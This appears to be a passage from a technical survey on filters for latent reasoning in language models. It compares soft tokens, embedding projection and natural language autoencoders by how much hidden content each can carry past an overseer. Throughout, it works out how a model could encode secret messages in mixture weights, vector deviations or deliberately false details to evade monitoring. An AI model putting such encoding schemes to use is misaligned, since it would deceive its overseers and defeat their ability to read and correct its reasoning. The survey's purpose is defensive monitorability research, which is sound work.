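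Lee and colleagues read samples of the written steps assigned to common codes. The steps under one code were additions, such as "$40 (coat) + $30 (shoes) = $70", and those under another were subtractions. To test whether these groupings matter, they assigned codes from random vectors instead of the content of the steps, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.2% to 35.3%. The samples show what the codes meant in the training data, but the researchers did not check whether the finished model uses each code in the same way.

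Before assigning codes in CIRF, Lee and colleagues subtract the average of a question's step vectors from each one, which might also be useful in a filter. This removes most of what the steps have in common, such as the subject of the question. With 128 codes, it reduced the measured statistical link between codes and particular questions from 0.113 to zero. It would also remove a hidden signal that was the same in every step, such as a marker of the user's politics. However, computing the average requires all the steps, so a model could not do this between one step and the next.

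*Token Assorted* and DLR both include a decoder that turns codes back into text. *Token Assorted* suggests that its decoder reduces the safety concerns about reasoning that people cannot read, which seems too optimistic. A 10-bit code can distinguish only 1,024 possibilities, far too few to specify 16 tokens of text, so the decoder has to supply most of the wording. It also receives a summary of the question. A sensible-looking translation may therefore come largely from the question and the decoder's knowledge of typical solutions.

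DLR's decoder receives only the codes, so its output is better evidence of what they contain. In one problem, Eliza earns 10 dollars an hour for her first 40 hours and 1.2 times as much for overtime, and she works 45 hours. The decoder produced the right calculations, 40×10=400 and 5×12=60, but called her Ethan and mentioned "extra comic pays". Chang, Liu and colleagues consider such mistakes unimportant, and they may be unimportant for checking arithmetic. But the mistakes also show that the decoder adds details that aren't in the codes. An overseer reading "Ethan" can't tell that the name is a guess.

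DLR goes further than the other systems by training for readability. During reinforcement learning, another language model tries to answer the question using the decoded text, and the reasoning model gets an extra reward if that answer is correct. This reward also improved accuracy on GSM8K, where a version based on Qwen3-VL-4B scored 63.3% with it and 59.6% without it.

The reward encourages codes whose translation is useful, but it does not penalise a code for having a second meaning. Chang, Liu and colleagues keep the decoder fixed at this stage, so if the model starts using a code differently, the decoder will keep giving the old translation. The reward would discourage the change only if the old translation led the other model to a wrong answer, which may not happen, because that model can sometimes solve the problem from the question alone.

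Nobody has worked out what any of the 64 tokens in Abstract Chain-of-Thought means. Ramji and colleagues found that a few tokens become very common and most stay rare, roughly as words do in natural languages. They take this as a sign that the model has learned meaningful concepts, but the evidence is weak because even random typing produces a similar pattern. They also suggest that the tokens could help people monitor a model's reasoning. At present the tokens make monitoring harder, because a model that used to explain its steps in words now writes strings of letters such as "C AE F A BB D", and training has rewarded it only for the quality of its answers.

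## Replacing vectors with vocabulary embeddings

Every language model has vectors whose meanings people already know, the embeddings of its vocabulary. A filter could rebuild each latent vector from these embeddings and pass only the rebuilt version to the next step. A vocabulary readout, by contrast, leaves the original vector in use, so anything the readout misses still reaches the next step. How much information still gets through the filter depends on how many embeddings it combines and how finely it can set their proportions.

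### One token, a few tokens or all of them

The filter starts with a vocabulary readout of the hidden state *h*, which gives a probability *pᵢ* for each token *i*.

The strictest version passes on only the embedding of the most likely token. An ordinary model does the same when it writes without random sampling, so this filter turns latent reasoning back into text, which people can read and another model can paraphrase. It may also discard much of the information that latent reasoning depends on. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's crossword problem, the top token of Coconut's first vector was a formatting marker and the useful numbers 3 and 10 ranked just below it, so only the marker would reach the next step.

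A soft token keeps every candidate in proportion to its probability:

*z* = Σ *pᵢeᵢ*,

where *eᵢ* is the embedding of token *i* and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A compromise is to keep only the *n* most likely tokens, rescale their probabilities so that they add up to 1, and average those embeddings.

Suppose a model had only three tokens, with two numbers per embedding: (2, 0) for "2", (0, 2) for "3" and (−1, −1) for "4". In the grass-cutting problem, it gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The soft token is 0.6 × (2, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 2) + 0.1 × (−1, −1) = (1.1, 0.5). Keeping only the top two tokens rescales their weights to ⅔ and ⅓ and gives (1.33, 0.67). Keeping only the top one gives (2, 0), the embedding of "2".

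### How much a mixture can carry

There are about 2.7 × 10²¹ ways to choose five tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary, so the choice alone can carry 71 bits. The five weights have to add up to 1, so only four can vary freely. At 8 bits each, those four add another 32 bits.

| What the filter passes on | Most bits per step in GPT-2 |
|---|---|
| One token | 15.6 |
| Five tokens with equal weights | 71 |
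| Five tokens with four free weights at 8 bits | 103 |
| An average of all tokens, at 16 bits per number | 12,288 |

An overseer who sees only the strongest token at each step misses the other 88 of the 103 bits. A model could encode the election year from Roger and Greenblatt's sycophancy experiment in a single weight. The strongest token would be an ordinary word, and the second-strongest token would have a weight of 10% for 1952, 11% for 1956, and so on up to 27% for 2020.

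Averaging over the whole vocabulary may remove nothing. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its embeddings and its output, so *z* is the gradient of log Σ exp(*eᵢ* · *h*). This function is strictly convex if the embeddings spread over all 768 dimensions, as 50,257 learned embeddings almost certainly do. A strictly convex function has a different gradient at every point, so different hidden states produce different soft tokens, except where limited numerical precision merges them. When one token has nearly all the probability, changes in the other tokens' probabilities move *z* too little for 16-bit numbers to represent.

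Without special training, models produce mixtures much less rich than these limits allow. *The Illusion of Superposition?* measured the entropy of the mixture weights in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, and found an average of 0.18 nats, about the same as a 96% to 4% split between two tokens. The filter would still allow more even mixtures if training rewarded a model for using the weights.

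### Soft tokens in ordinary reasoning models

Most work on soft tokens uses models that learned to reason in writing and have had no latent training, so the results don't show how much a filter would reduce Coconut's performance. They do show whether a model can reason from averaged embeddings at all. The researchers wanted better or shorter reasoning, and none of them tested whether averaging removes hidden content.

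*Soft Thinking* (Zhang, He et al., 2025) replaces each written reasoning token with an average of the most likely ones, usually ten or fifteen, and then lets the model write its answer normally. In tests on three models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, average accuracy was 1.1 to 2.5 points higher than with written reasoning on mathematics and science questions, and 0.5 to 0.9 points higher on programming problems. The reasoning was also 12 to 22% shorter.

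The results depended heavily on the form of the average. When the researchers instead fed back QwQ-32B's raw hidden states, as Coconut does, the model solved none of the AIME 2024 problems and kept generating until it reached the length limit. With an equally weighted average of the top five tokens, it solved only 6.7%. Giving all the chosen tokens the same weight would be a simple way to close the weight channel, but this result suggests that it would hurt accuracy. A model trained with equal weights might do better.

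The gains also depended on a stopping rule. Because the models had never received averaged embeddings, they tended to fall into endless repetition, so Zhang and colleagues ended the reasoning once the model had been very confident for a set number of steps in a row. Without this rule, soft tokens did worse than written reasoning. The written-reasoning baselines had no such rule, and the researchers reported the best of the settings they tried.

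In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran Zhang and colleagues' software on three 32-billion-parameter models and eight benchmarks. Plain soft tokens lowered average accuracy by 2.3 to 6.4 points compared with ordinary sampled text. In *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling*, Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025) also found that plain mixtures usually hurt performance. The largest drop was 22.9 points, for a 49-billion-parameter model on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. All three studies tested QwQ-32B.

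| Study and task | Written reasoning | Plain soft tokens | Modified soft tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, AIME 2024 | 76.9% | 73.3% | 83.3% (early stopping) |
| Zhang and colleagues, LiveCodeBench | 62.0% | 57.0% | 62.7% (early stopping) |
| Wu and colleagues, average of eight | 82.4% | 80.1% | 83.0% (random weights) |
| Zhuang and colleagues, average of four | 72.9% | 61.0% | 74.2% (sampled token favoured) |

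AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.

The modification in the last row is called Mixture of Inputs. The model samples a token as usual, and the next input combines that token with the distribution it came from. The weight of token *i* is

*wᵢ* = (*H pᵢ* + (*β* + 1 − *H*) *yᵢ*) / (*β* + 1),

where *yᵢ* is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for all others, *H* is the entropy of the distribution divided by its largest possible value, and *β* is a setting. With *β* at 1 and GPT-2's vocabulary size, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give an *H* of about 0.08. If the model samples "2", the next input is 98.3% "2", 1.2% "3" and 0.4% "4". Mixture of Inputs is thus very close to written reasoning, with a faint extra signal in the weights.

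Zhuang and colleagues report that this raised accuracy by an average of 1.8 points across four models and four benchmarks. Part of the gain may come from tuning, since they chose the best of six values for *β* on two of the benchmarks, and written reasoning has no such setting to tune. If the gain is real, models can use very small weights, and a message could be hidden in them.

### Whether models use more than the strongest token

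Soft tokens are meant to let a model follow several lines of reasoning at once. To test this, Wu and colleagues examined nearly a million reasoning steps by QwQ-32B. At each step, they compared the model's next prediction after the full soft token with its predictions after only the strongest token in the mixture and after only the runner-up. The soft token and the strongest token gave almost the same prediction, while the runner-up often gave a completely different one.

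That result is not very surprising, since the strongest token usually has nearly all the weight. A more demanding test mixed two tokens with different continuations, weighted 60% and 40%. Vocabulary readouts from the model's first two or three layers showed signs of both continuations. In higher layers, the weaker token's continuation faded, and the readout came to match the stronger token's continuation completely.

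*The Illusion of Superposition?* reached the same conclusion with a different method. At every fiftieth step, the researchers replaced QwQ-32B's soft token with the token that had the most weight in it, then compared the hidden states that the two produced. Their average cosine similarity was 0.996. Even when the weights were more evenly spread, they were mostly divided among prepositions or punctuation marks, not among ways of solving the problem.

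Models seem to learn to settle on one token during ordinary training. The researchers gave equal mixtures of random tokens to Pythia-1B, a small open model, and measured how many candidate tokens remained likely in its readout at each layer. The number dropped sharply in the last layers of the trained model but stayed high in a copy with random weights. The drop developed gradually across checkpoints saved during training.

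If only the strongest token affects a model's output, replacing soft tokens with single tokens should lose little, and the hidden capacity the model can use is closer to 15 bits than to 103. But the weaker tokens do have some effect. Wu and colleagues found that reasoning with soft tokens gradually drifted from the text the model would have written by always choosing the most likely token.

Models can also learn to represent several possible next steps at once. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, small models trained from scratch on a simplified version of ProsQA put most of the weight in their latent vectors on the correct next step and some on its alternatives. A two-layer model solved 94.5% of puzzles with its vectors and 13.8% without them. These models passed raw hidden states from one step to the next, but the result suggests that QwQ-32B's insensitivity to weights comes from its training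 and can't safely be assumed of future models.

### Randomizing the weights

Wu and colleagues thought that plain soft tokens did badly because they remove the randomness of sampling, so the model keeps following its most confident path. The results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B fit this explanation well. It scored 72.1% with soft tokens, 71.6% when it always wrote the most likely token, and 78.5% with sampling. The explanation doesn't account for QwQ-32B, which did slightly better without sampling than with it, and still lost two points with soft tokens.

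Their remedy was to randomize the weights. They draw a number *gᵢ* for each token from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, and set the new weight of token *i* to

exp((*gᵢ* + ln *pᵢ*)/*τ*) / Σ exp((*gₖ* + ln *pₖ*)/*τ*),

where the sum runs over all tokens *k*. The setting *τ* controls how evenly the weights spread. As it approaches zero, one token takes all the weight and the method becomes ordinary sampling. With *τ* at 0.5, all three models did slightly better than with written reasoning, by 0.4 to 1.1 points.

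This result is encouraging for a filter, because the noise also garbles messages in the weights. Suppose a model encodes one bit by giving "2" and "3" weights of 75% and 25%, or the reverse. The formula makes each token the heaviest with a probability equal to its original weight, so a reader who checks which one is heavier will be wrong a quarter of the time. That reader recovers about 0.19 bits, and one who uses the exact weights recovers a little more. The 18 levels of the election-year code, which are one percentage point apart, would become hard to tell apart.

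So in models that already reason with soft tokens, this kind of noise could both remove the most fine-grained hidden content and improve accuracy. A model could still get a bit of information through the noise by repeating it over many steps, and the choice of tokens would still carry information, as it does in written text. *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025) includes a version that also draws the tokens in the mixture at random.

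Training could undo some of this. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to soft tokens with Gumbel noise. A model trained this way could learn to use the mixture weights in any way that raises its reward despite the noise.

### What averages of embeddings cannot reach

The set of all weighted averages of the embeddings is called their convex hull. In the three-token example, it is the triangle with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−1, −1). The point (3, 3) lies outside the triangle, so no choice of weights can produce it. Lv, Wang and colleagues argue in *Beyond Tokens* that a model's hidden states typically lie outside the hull of its embeddings, so replacing a hidden state with a soft token loses some of its information.

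They assume this without measuring it, but geometry makes it very plausible. Suppose GPT-2's embeddings were random, with each of the 768 numbers drawn from a standard bell curve. A new vector drawn the same way would be about 28 units long. Of the 50,257 embeddings, the one reaching furthest in that vector's direction would extend only a little over 4 units, and no average of embeddings can reach further than that. The new vector would therefore be far outside the hull, even though it came from the same distribution. Real embeddings are not random, but hidden states also have a different distribution from embeddings. Deng, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, compared the two in Llama-3.2-1B and found clearly separate clouds with different averages and variances.

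A soft projection maps every vector outside the hull to a point inside it. In the example, if the embeddings also serve as the output matrix, the vector (3, 3) gives scores of 6, 6 and −6. Softmax turns these into weights of almost exactly ½, ½ and 0, so the soft token is approximately (1, 1). The vector (10, 10) gives the same result to within one part in 100,000, and at 16 bits per number the two soft tokens are identical. The projection thus removes some information by moving distant vectors close to the edge of the hull, and what it removes depends on the geometry, not on whether a person could have read it.

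The hull is less useful in larger models, where a hidden state's position alone is little evidence of its content. Zhang and colleagues note that models with more than about seven billion parameters usually have separate embedding and output matrices, so their hidden states and embeddings are in different coordinate systems. A hidden state could be far outside the hull and still contain no information beyond its token probabilities.

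Lv and colleagues try to recover what the projection loses. They subtract the soft token from the hidden state, project the remainder in the same way, and repeat. They add the later projections to the first with decreasing weights. The total weight exceeds 1, so the result can leave the hull. The model uses these vectors only when its next-token prediction is uncertain, and generates ordinary text otherwise.

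| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 68.0% | 28.4% |
| Raw hidden states | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Soft tokens | 68.3% | 29.6% |
| Soft tokens plus remainders | 70.4% | 36.1% |

The gain on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, is large. Leaving the hull probably doesn't explain it, because accuracy was only slightly lower when the researchers rescaled the weights to add up to 1, which keeps the result inside the hull. A filter should not copy this method, because it puts back exactly the content that the projection took out, including any hidden content.

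### Projecting a finished latent reasoner

Coconut and CODI models learned to use vectors that probably lie outside the hull. Projecting those vectors after training would harm the model by removing some useful content and supplying the rest in a form it had never received during its latent steps.

None of the studies above took a trained Coconut or CODI model, projected its vectors onto the vocabulary embeddings as it reasoned, and measured its accuracy. The experiment would take little compute. After each latent step, the software would compute the token probabilities, average the token embeddings using those probabilities as weights, and feed the result back to the model in place of the original vector. GSM8K would be a suitable test, unlike ProsQA.

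Dilgren and Wiegreffe's GPT-2 Coconut model solved 33.1% of GSM8K problems with its own vectors and about 7% with averaged vectors that contained nothing about the question. If the model scored close to 33% with projected vectors, that would show that nearly everything useful in the vectors can be expressed as a mixture of tokens. A score near 7% would be harder to interpret, because the projection could have either removed content or put the vectors in an unfamiliar form. Briefly retraining the model with the projection in place would help distinguish these causes, since retraining can help the model adapt to a new form but can't restore lost content.

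Comparing replacements built from the top one, the top five and all tokens would show how much of the useful content is in the less probable tokens. The results would probably vary a lot between models. Averaging the embeddings of the top ten tokens might change little in most of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's models, but it would discard much more in CODI on Llama-3.2-1B, whose readouts spread probability over thousands of tokens.

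Hidden capacity would need a separate test with a planted message.

### Training under the constraint

A model trained with the projection from the start can learn to encode its reasoning in a form that the projection preserves. Deng and colleagues built such a model and compared it with a version that used raw hidden states.

Their training has two stages. In the first, an encoder reads the written solution in short segments and produces a hidden state for each, which is converted into token probabilities and then into a soft token. The soft tokens must contain enough information to reconstruct the rest of the solution and the answer. In the second stage, the main model sees only the question and learns to produce the same token probabilities itself, with fresh Gumbel noise added to the targets each time.

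| Model and task | Written reasoning | Raw hidden states | Soft tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 49.4% | 41.1% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 73.8% | 67.8% | 79.8% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2024 | 17.7% | 7.8% | 19.2% |

Here the constraint raised accuracy by 11 to 12 points over raw hidden states. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the model's early layers being adjusted to token embeddings, which makes inputs that resemble embeddings easier to learn from. On GSM8K, the model needed about 13 soft tokens per problem, compared with 70 written tokens.

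The advantage may be smaller than it looks. The method uses token probabilities as training targets, which suits soft tokens better than raw vectors. A better raw-vector method also exists. CODI's published GSM8K score with a Llama-3.2-1B base is 55.6%, which is higher than the soft tokens' score. On the harder problems, the researchers limited all reasoning to about 4,000 tokens. Written solutions to AIME problems averaged 4,016 tokens, so the limit must have cut many of them short.

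Still, this is the best evidence that a latent reasoner can work within the hull with little or no loss in performance. Projecting a finished model's vectors into the hull might reduce performance much more, and the two losses should be reported separately.

The trained model also seems to use the weights. Deng and colleagues wrote out alternative solutions to the same problems and checked how much probability the soft tokens gave to the numbers and operations in each. By their measure, the probability was spread over three or four solutions on average, and the second most likely solution had more than 60% as much support as the first. They see this as parallel reasoning, though it may partly reflect numbers that several solutions share. Either way, the strongest token at each step is a poor summary of the full set of weights. An overseer would have to read all of them, and a message could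 be hidden among weights that look like ordinary alternatives.

Because the targets come from written solutions, this training puts little pressure on a model to develop a private code. Later reinforcement learning that rewards only the answers would remove that safeguard.

### Small departures from token embeddings

Instead of forcing vectors into the hull, developers could let them stray a little from real token embeddings. Kumar, Kaloga and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Latent Reasoning Induces Shorter Generations in LLMs*, treat a written chain of thought as a path that jumps from one embedding to the next, and train a model to follow that path approximately. A small added layer, *g*, predicts each jump from the current hidden state, and the next input is

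*êᵢ* = *êᵢ₋₁* + *g*(*hᵢ₋₁*).

Training penalizes the squared difference between the predicted jump and the real one. When reasoning, the model takes a fixed number of these latent steps, often ten, then continues in ordinary text.

The method makes reasoning much shorter. With Qwen3-1.7B, the median correct solution to a MATH-500 problem took 334 steps, including latent ones, compared with 1,876 for the same base model trained to reason in writing. With a limit of 2,048 steps, Kumar and colleagues' model solved 54.4% of the problems, compared with 50.0% for Soft Thinking and 44.2% for written reasoning. With a limit of 4,096, written reasoning did as well as their model and often better.

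But the departures did not stay small. Kumar and colleagues matched each latent vector to the most similar point in a written solution and compared it with the token embedding there. After the last of ten steps, the average cosine similarity was only about 0.015, so the vectors were almost at right angles to the embeddings they were supposed to approximate. In less than 0.3% of cases, at least one of the ten tokens nearest to a latent vector appeared in the next 32 tokens of the written solution. Errors add up because each predicted jump starts from the previous latent vector instead of a real embedding.

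A stricter design could pull each vector back to within a fixed distance of the nearest embedding. That would stop the drift, but the vector could still differ from the embedding in 768 directions, each of which can carry information. By Shannon's formula, even with added noise as large as the largest permitted difference, these differences could carry up to 384 bits per vector, in addition to the 15.6 bits in the choice of token. Much stronger noise would remove this extra capacity, but it would also make the differences useless for reasoning.

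One of Kumar and colleagues' control experiments suggests the simpler option of replacing the vectors with a vocabulary embedding. On 300 problems, they replaced all ten latent vectors with the embedding of the marker that opens the model's reasoning, so the vectors could no longer carry any information about the question. Accuracy was 76.0%, compared with 72.3% for the normal version, a difference that could be due to chance. But the median length rose from about 184 steps to 948, because the model went back to reasoning in text.

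## Translating vectors into sentences and back

An average of token embeddings can represent a mixture of words, but not a statement such as "the grass grows 2 inches between cuts". A text round trip uses whole sentences instead. One model describes the latent vector in words, a second model paraphrases the description, and a third builds a new vector from the paraphrase alone. The next reasoning step receives only the new vector.

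Translating vectors into sentences and back is the filter closest to paraphrasing written reasoning, because its middle step is to paraphrase a written description. It would also let overseers remove content selectively, which noise and rounding cannot do. If the description of a step in a sum mentioned the user's politics, a context-aware paraphraser like Roger and Greenblatt's could drop that sentence and keep the rest. The hard part is building the translators that turn vectors into sentences and sentences back into vectors.

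### Natural language autoencoders

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic built one translator from vectors to sentences and another from sentences back to vectors. They presented the method as an interpretability tool for reading what Claude models represent internally, not as a filter. Roger and Greenblatt had proposed a similar design, the Consistency Lens, in 2023.

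A natural language autoencoder has two parts, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer reads a prompt that asks for a description, in which a hidden state from one layer of the model replaces one token. That layer is typically two-thirds of the way through the model. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages, fewer than 500 tokens in all. The reconstructor, which lacks the layers after that one, reads the description and outputs a vector.

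Training minimises the average of

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²,

where *h* is the original hidden state, scaled to length 1, and *ĥ* is the rebuilt one. The reconstructor can learn from this error directly. The verbalizer affects the error only through its choice of words, so it learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer the rebuilt vector comes to the original.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore added a warm start. They showed Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to write these guesses from the matching hidden states, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse. During reinforcement learning, a penalty discourages the verbalizer from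 drifting far from what it learned in the warm start.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²),

where *h̄* is the average hidden state. A reconstructor that always outputs the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The warm start alone usually reaches 0.3 to 0.4. The fully trained autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

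This training creates the same conflict that led CycleGAN to hide details in its maps. A description has to resemble ordinary prose but also contain enough information to rebuild a vector of several thousand numbers. If the two parts developed a private code, the description could carry a hidden message from the original vector without anyone noticing.

### Rewording the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code by changing the descriptions and measuring how much reconstruction quality dropped. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their passages or translating them into French caused only small drops, which did not grow as training went on. Cutting each description to two or three sentences caused much larger drops, as did removing contradictory claims. Both of these changes delete information, so the researchers did not count this as clear evidence of a code.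 They still expect that enough training would produce one.

This is the best evidence so far for the middle step of a text round trip, and some of it comes from Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model from early 2026. A 500-token description is about 2 kilobytes. If paraphrasing limited hidden content to 3 bits per kilobyte, as in Roger and Greenblatt's tests, each vector could carry only 6 or 7 hidden bits. A single GPT-2 token can carry more than twice as many.

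Explained variance is a poor measure for detecting codes, however. A direction that accounts for a thousandth of the variance can hold a clear yes or no, and losing it would lower the score by only 0.001. The small drops after rewording therefore don't show whether any small code was lost or survived.

But the same bluntness makes the verbalizer less likely to describe faint signals, so translating a vector into a sentence and back would probably remove many faint codes. It might also remove useful reasoning, because Aswal and colleagues found that the directions that matter for arithmetic are not always prominent.

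### Putting a rebuilt vector back into the model

An autoencoder that explains 60 to 80% of the variance leaves 20 to 40% unexplained, so the error in a rebuilt vector is typically 45 to 63% as long as the original's deviation from the average. The size of this error doesn't measure how much capability the model would lose by using the rebuilt vector, because the model might depend on what the description left out or ignore all of it.

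To find out, researchers would have to replace hidden states with vectors rebuilt from unedited descriptions, then measure how well the model works. Luo and colleagues did this with their diffusion model, and prediction loss rose by 0.05. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't report prediction loss or task accuracy after such a replacement.

The researchers did test vectors rebuilt from edited descriptions. In one case, Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the description of its hidden state at the line break already mentions a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, along with related words, then rebuilt one vector from the original description and one from the edited version. They added the difference between the two vectors to the model's hidden state.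 This worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though some of the lines were odd.

A filter would have to replace more of the original vector, because most of it stayed in place here. In an appendix, the researchers describe replacing the hidden state's direction entirely with that of the vector rebuilt from the edited description. This did not change the rhyme on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" on the older Claude Haiku 3.5. For Haiku, they used an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier work had located the model's plan.

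The Haiku result shows that a vector built only from text can carry a plan that the model follows. However, the result covers one position in one poem and doesn't show what other abilities the replacement damaged. The replacement may have failed on Opus 4.6 because the plan was stored in other layers or positions, or because the reconstruction was too inaccurate.

### False descriptions that still work

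The descriptions contain many false claims. Claims about the general theme are more reliable than claims about details. For example, for a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim on a related subject worsened it more than deleting an unrelated false claim, so some false claims seem to carry useful information.

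In a robustness study cited in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026), researchers warm-started one autoencoder on deliberately implausible descriptions. After full training, it explained 0.68 of the variance, almost as much as the 0.70 explained by a standard autoencoder. But only 0.7% of its claims were plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard one, which is also very low.

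This is a serious weakness in a filter, because a paraphraser has to preserve a description's meaning and usually can't distinguish a false detail that is a harmless mistake from one that carries a hidden message. Suppose the two translators developed a code in which the description names a different Korean king for each election year. The king's name would survive paraphrasing, as made-up names did in Roger and Greenblatt's experiments, so the estimate of 6 or 7 hidden bits per vector may be too low.

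Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough information to identify a vector and still be wrong about what the vector does. Successfully reconstructing the vector from the sentence shows only that the sentence contains that information.

### Why reconstruction cannot certify meaning

Denamganaï proves a stronger version of this claim. Let *V* be the verbalizer, *R* the reconstructor and *σ* any rule that swaps texts one for one, so that no two texts become the same. Now change the verbalizer so that it applies *σ* to everything it writes, and change the reconstructor so that it reverses *σ* before reading. The rebuilt vector is

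*R*(*σ*⁻¹(*σ*(*V*(*h*)))) = *R*(*V*(*h*)),

which is the same as before. Every score that depends only on the rebuilt vector is therefore the same too. A person reading the descriptions, however, may now read something quite different.

For example, *σ* could swap "rewarded" and "penalized" wherever they occur. The autoencoder would reconstruct vectors just as well, but an overseer reading its sentences would learn the opposite of the truth. Even a perfect reconstruction score can't rule this out. The proof doesn't show that training produces such autoencoders, and the warm start makes an exact reversal of ordinary English unlikely.

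Rewording tests catch only some of these codes. Paraphrasing the text or translating it into French should break a code that depends on exact wording. But if the code consistently gives a concept the wrong name, a faithful paraphrase will keep that name, and the reconstructor can still decode it.

Denamganaï tested for private conventions by giving the descriptions to a reconstructor from another model family, using published autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. Gemma's reconstructor recovered at least as much information from Qwen's descriptions as Qwen's own did, which is good evidence that they contain no important private conventions. On Gemma's descriptions, Gemma's own reconstructor did better than Qwen's in part of the test, so Gemma's autoencoder seems to have developed some private conventions.

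The main experiment tested whether the descriptions help a reader tell accurate accounts of a conversation from false ones. A language model wrote a short, accurate account of some aspect of a conversation, then up to eight false versions that changed one or two details. Another model tried to pick out the accurate account using only a description of one hidden state near the end of the conversation. A score of 0% means the description helped no more than a description from a different conversation, and 100% means the model always picked the accurate account.

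The reader scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma when given the descriptions, compared with 92 to 100% when given the conversation itself. Matching a description to its conversation was much easier, and readers that used a reconstructor scored 58 to 74% for Qwen. The descriptions therefore preserve the subject much better than the details. Converting a vector to text and back could also lose details, such as the difference between 2 inches and 3.

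Part of the shortfall may arise because one hidden state need not contain every detail of a conversation. A second experiment largely avoids this problem. Denamganaï inserted hints into multiple-choice questions and checked whether each hint had caused the model's answer. A simple linear classifier could detect from the hidden state whether it had, so the state contained that information. But the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and readers could recover little about its influence from them.

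### Longer training and rewards for accuracy

More training doesn't necessarily fix these problems. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained several versions for Qwen3-8B and tested them at intervals during training. In the test most relevant to latent reasoning, the model answered mathematics problems without writing out any steps. A judge checked whether the description of its hidden state just before the answer mentioned a plausible method, such as Vieta's formula. Scores rose over the first 100 rounds but declined over the next 400, even though reconstruction kept improving.

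Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the method may not be very useful for rebuilding the vector, so longer training replaces it with something more useful. Developers could instead train the translators to preserve the model's accuracy. But like any filter judged by accuracy, the translators would also keep hidden content that improves the answer.

Another change they tested would help a filter more directly. For 50 extra rounds at the end of training, they rewarded claims that a judge could confirm from the text and penalised claims it could refute. Claims became substantially more accurate. The only clear loss was that the verbalizer's descriptions included fewer of the concepts that researchers had added to the hidden states. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

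Such a reward would make it harder to hide messages in false details, such as a wrong name for a king, but would do nothing about claims that nobody can check against the text, including claims about what the model plans to do next.

The same study suggests that a verbalizer can reveal information about a user. Qwen3-8B identified the native language of an essay's author more accurately from descriptions of its own hidden states than from the essay itself. In Roger and Greenblatt's sycophancy experiment, a good verbalizer might likewise describe the user as probably conservative. Translating that description back into a vector without editing it would preserve this information, but the overseer could at least read it and tell the paraphraser to remove it.

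### Vectors trained to stand for written steps

A natural language autoencoder has to translate vectors that the model was not trained to make translatable. Developers could instead train a latent reasoner so that each vector stands for a written step. Three methods do this, mainly to improve accuracy or make the reasoning explainable. None includes a test for hidden content.

*SIM-CoT* (2025) adds a second language model, a decoder, to Coconut or CODI during training. The decoder receives a single latent vector, without the question, and has to write the corresponding step, such as 10×3=30. Its errors are used to adjust both the vector and the decoder. This was meant to prevent the collapse seen in Coconut with five latent steps, when accuracy fell to 12.5%. Coconut's vectors had become nearly identical and had lost almost all information about which operation to perform.

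*Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents PMPS, a method that uses no decoder and instead compares the latent vectors with the hidden states that the same model has when it reasons in writing. PMPS describes both by their similarity to a shared set of learned reference vectors, called prototypes, and trains each side to predict the other's pattern of similarities. One latent vector can match several written tokens, and vice versa.

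*Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-Explainable Latent Reasoning (SELR), a method in which a model reasons in latent vectors and answers the question. The same model can then take the vectors as input again, without the question, and write out the reasoning they contain.

| Method and base model | Latent baseline | With the method | Written reasoning |
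|---|---|---|---|
| *SIM-CoT*, GPT-2 | 36.6% (Coconut) | 44.8% | 42.7% |
| *SIM-CoT*, GPT-2 | 42.0% (CODI) | 42.6% | 42.7% |
| *SIM-CoT*, Llama-3.2-1B | 52.7% (CODI) | 56.1% | 58.4% |
| *SIM-CoT*, Llama-3.1-8B | 61.1% (CODI) | 64.1% | 71.7% |
| PMPS, GPT-2 | 40.9% (CODI) | 44.4% | 42.5% |
| PMPS, Llama-3.2-1B | 53.9% (CODI) | 56.6% | 63.0% |
| SELR, Llama-3.2-1B | 30.8% (Coconut) | 42.5% | 64.1% |

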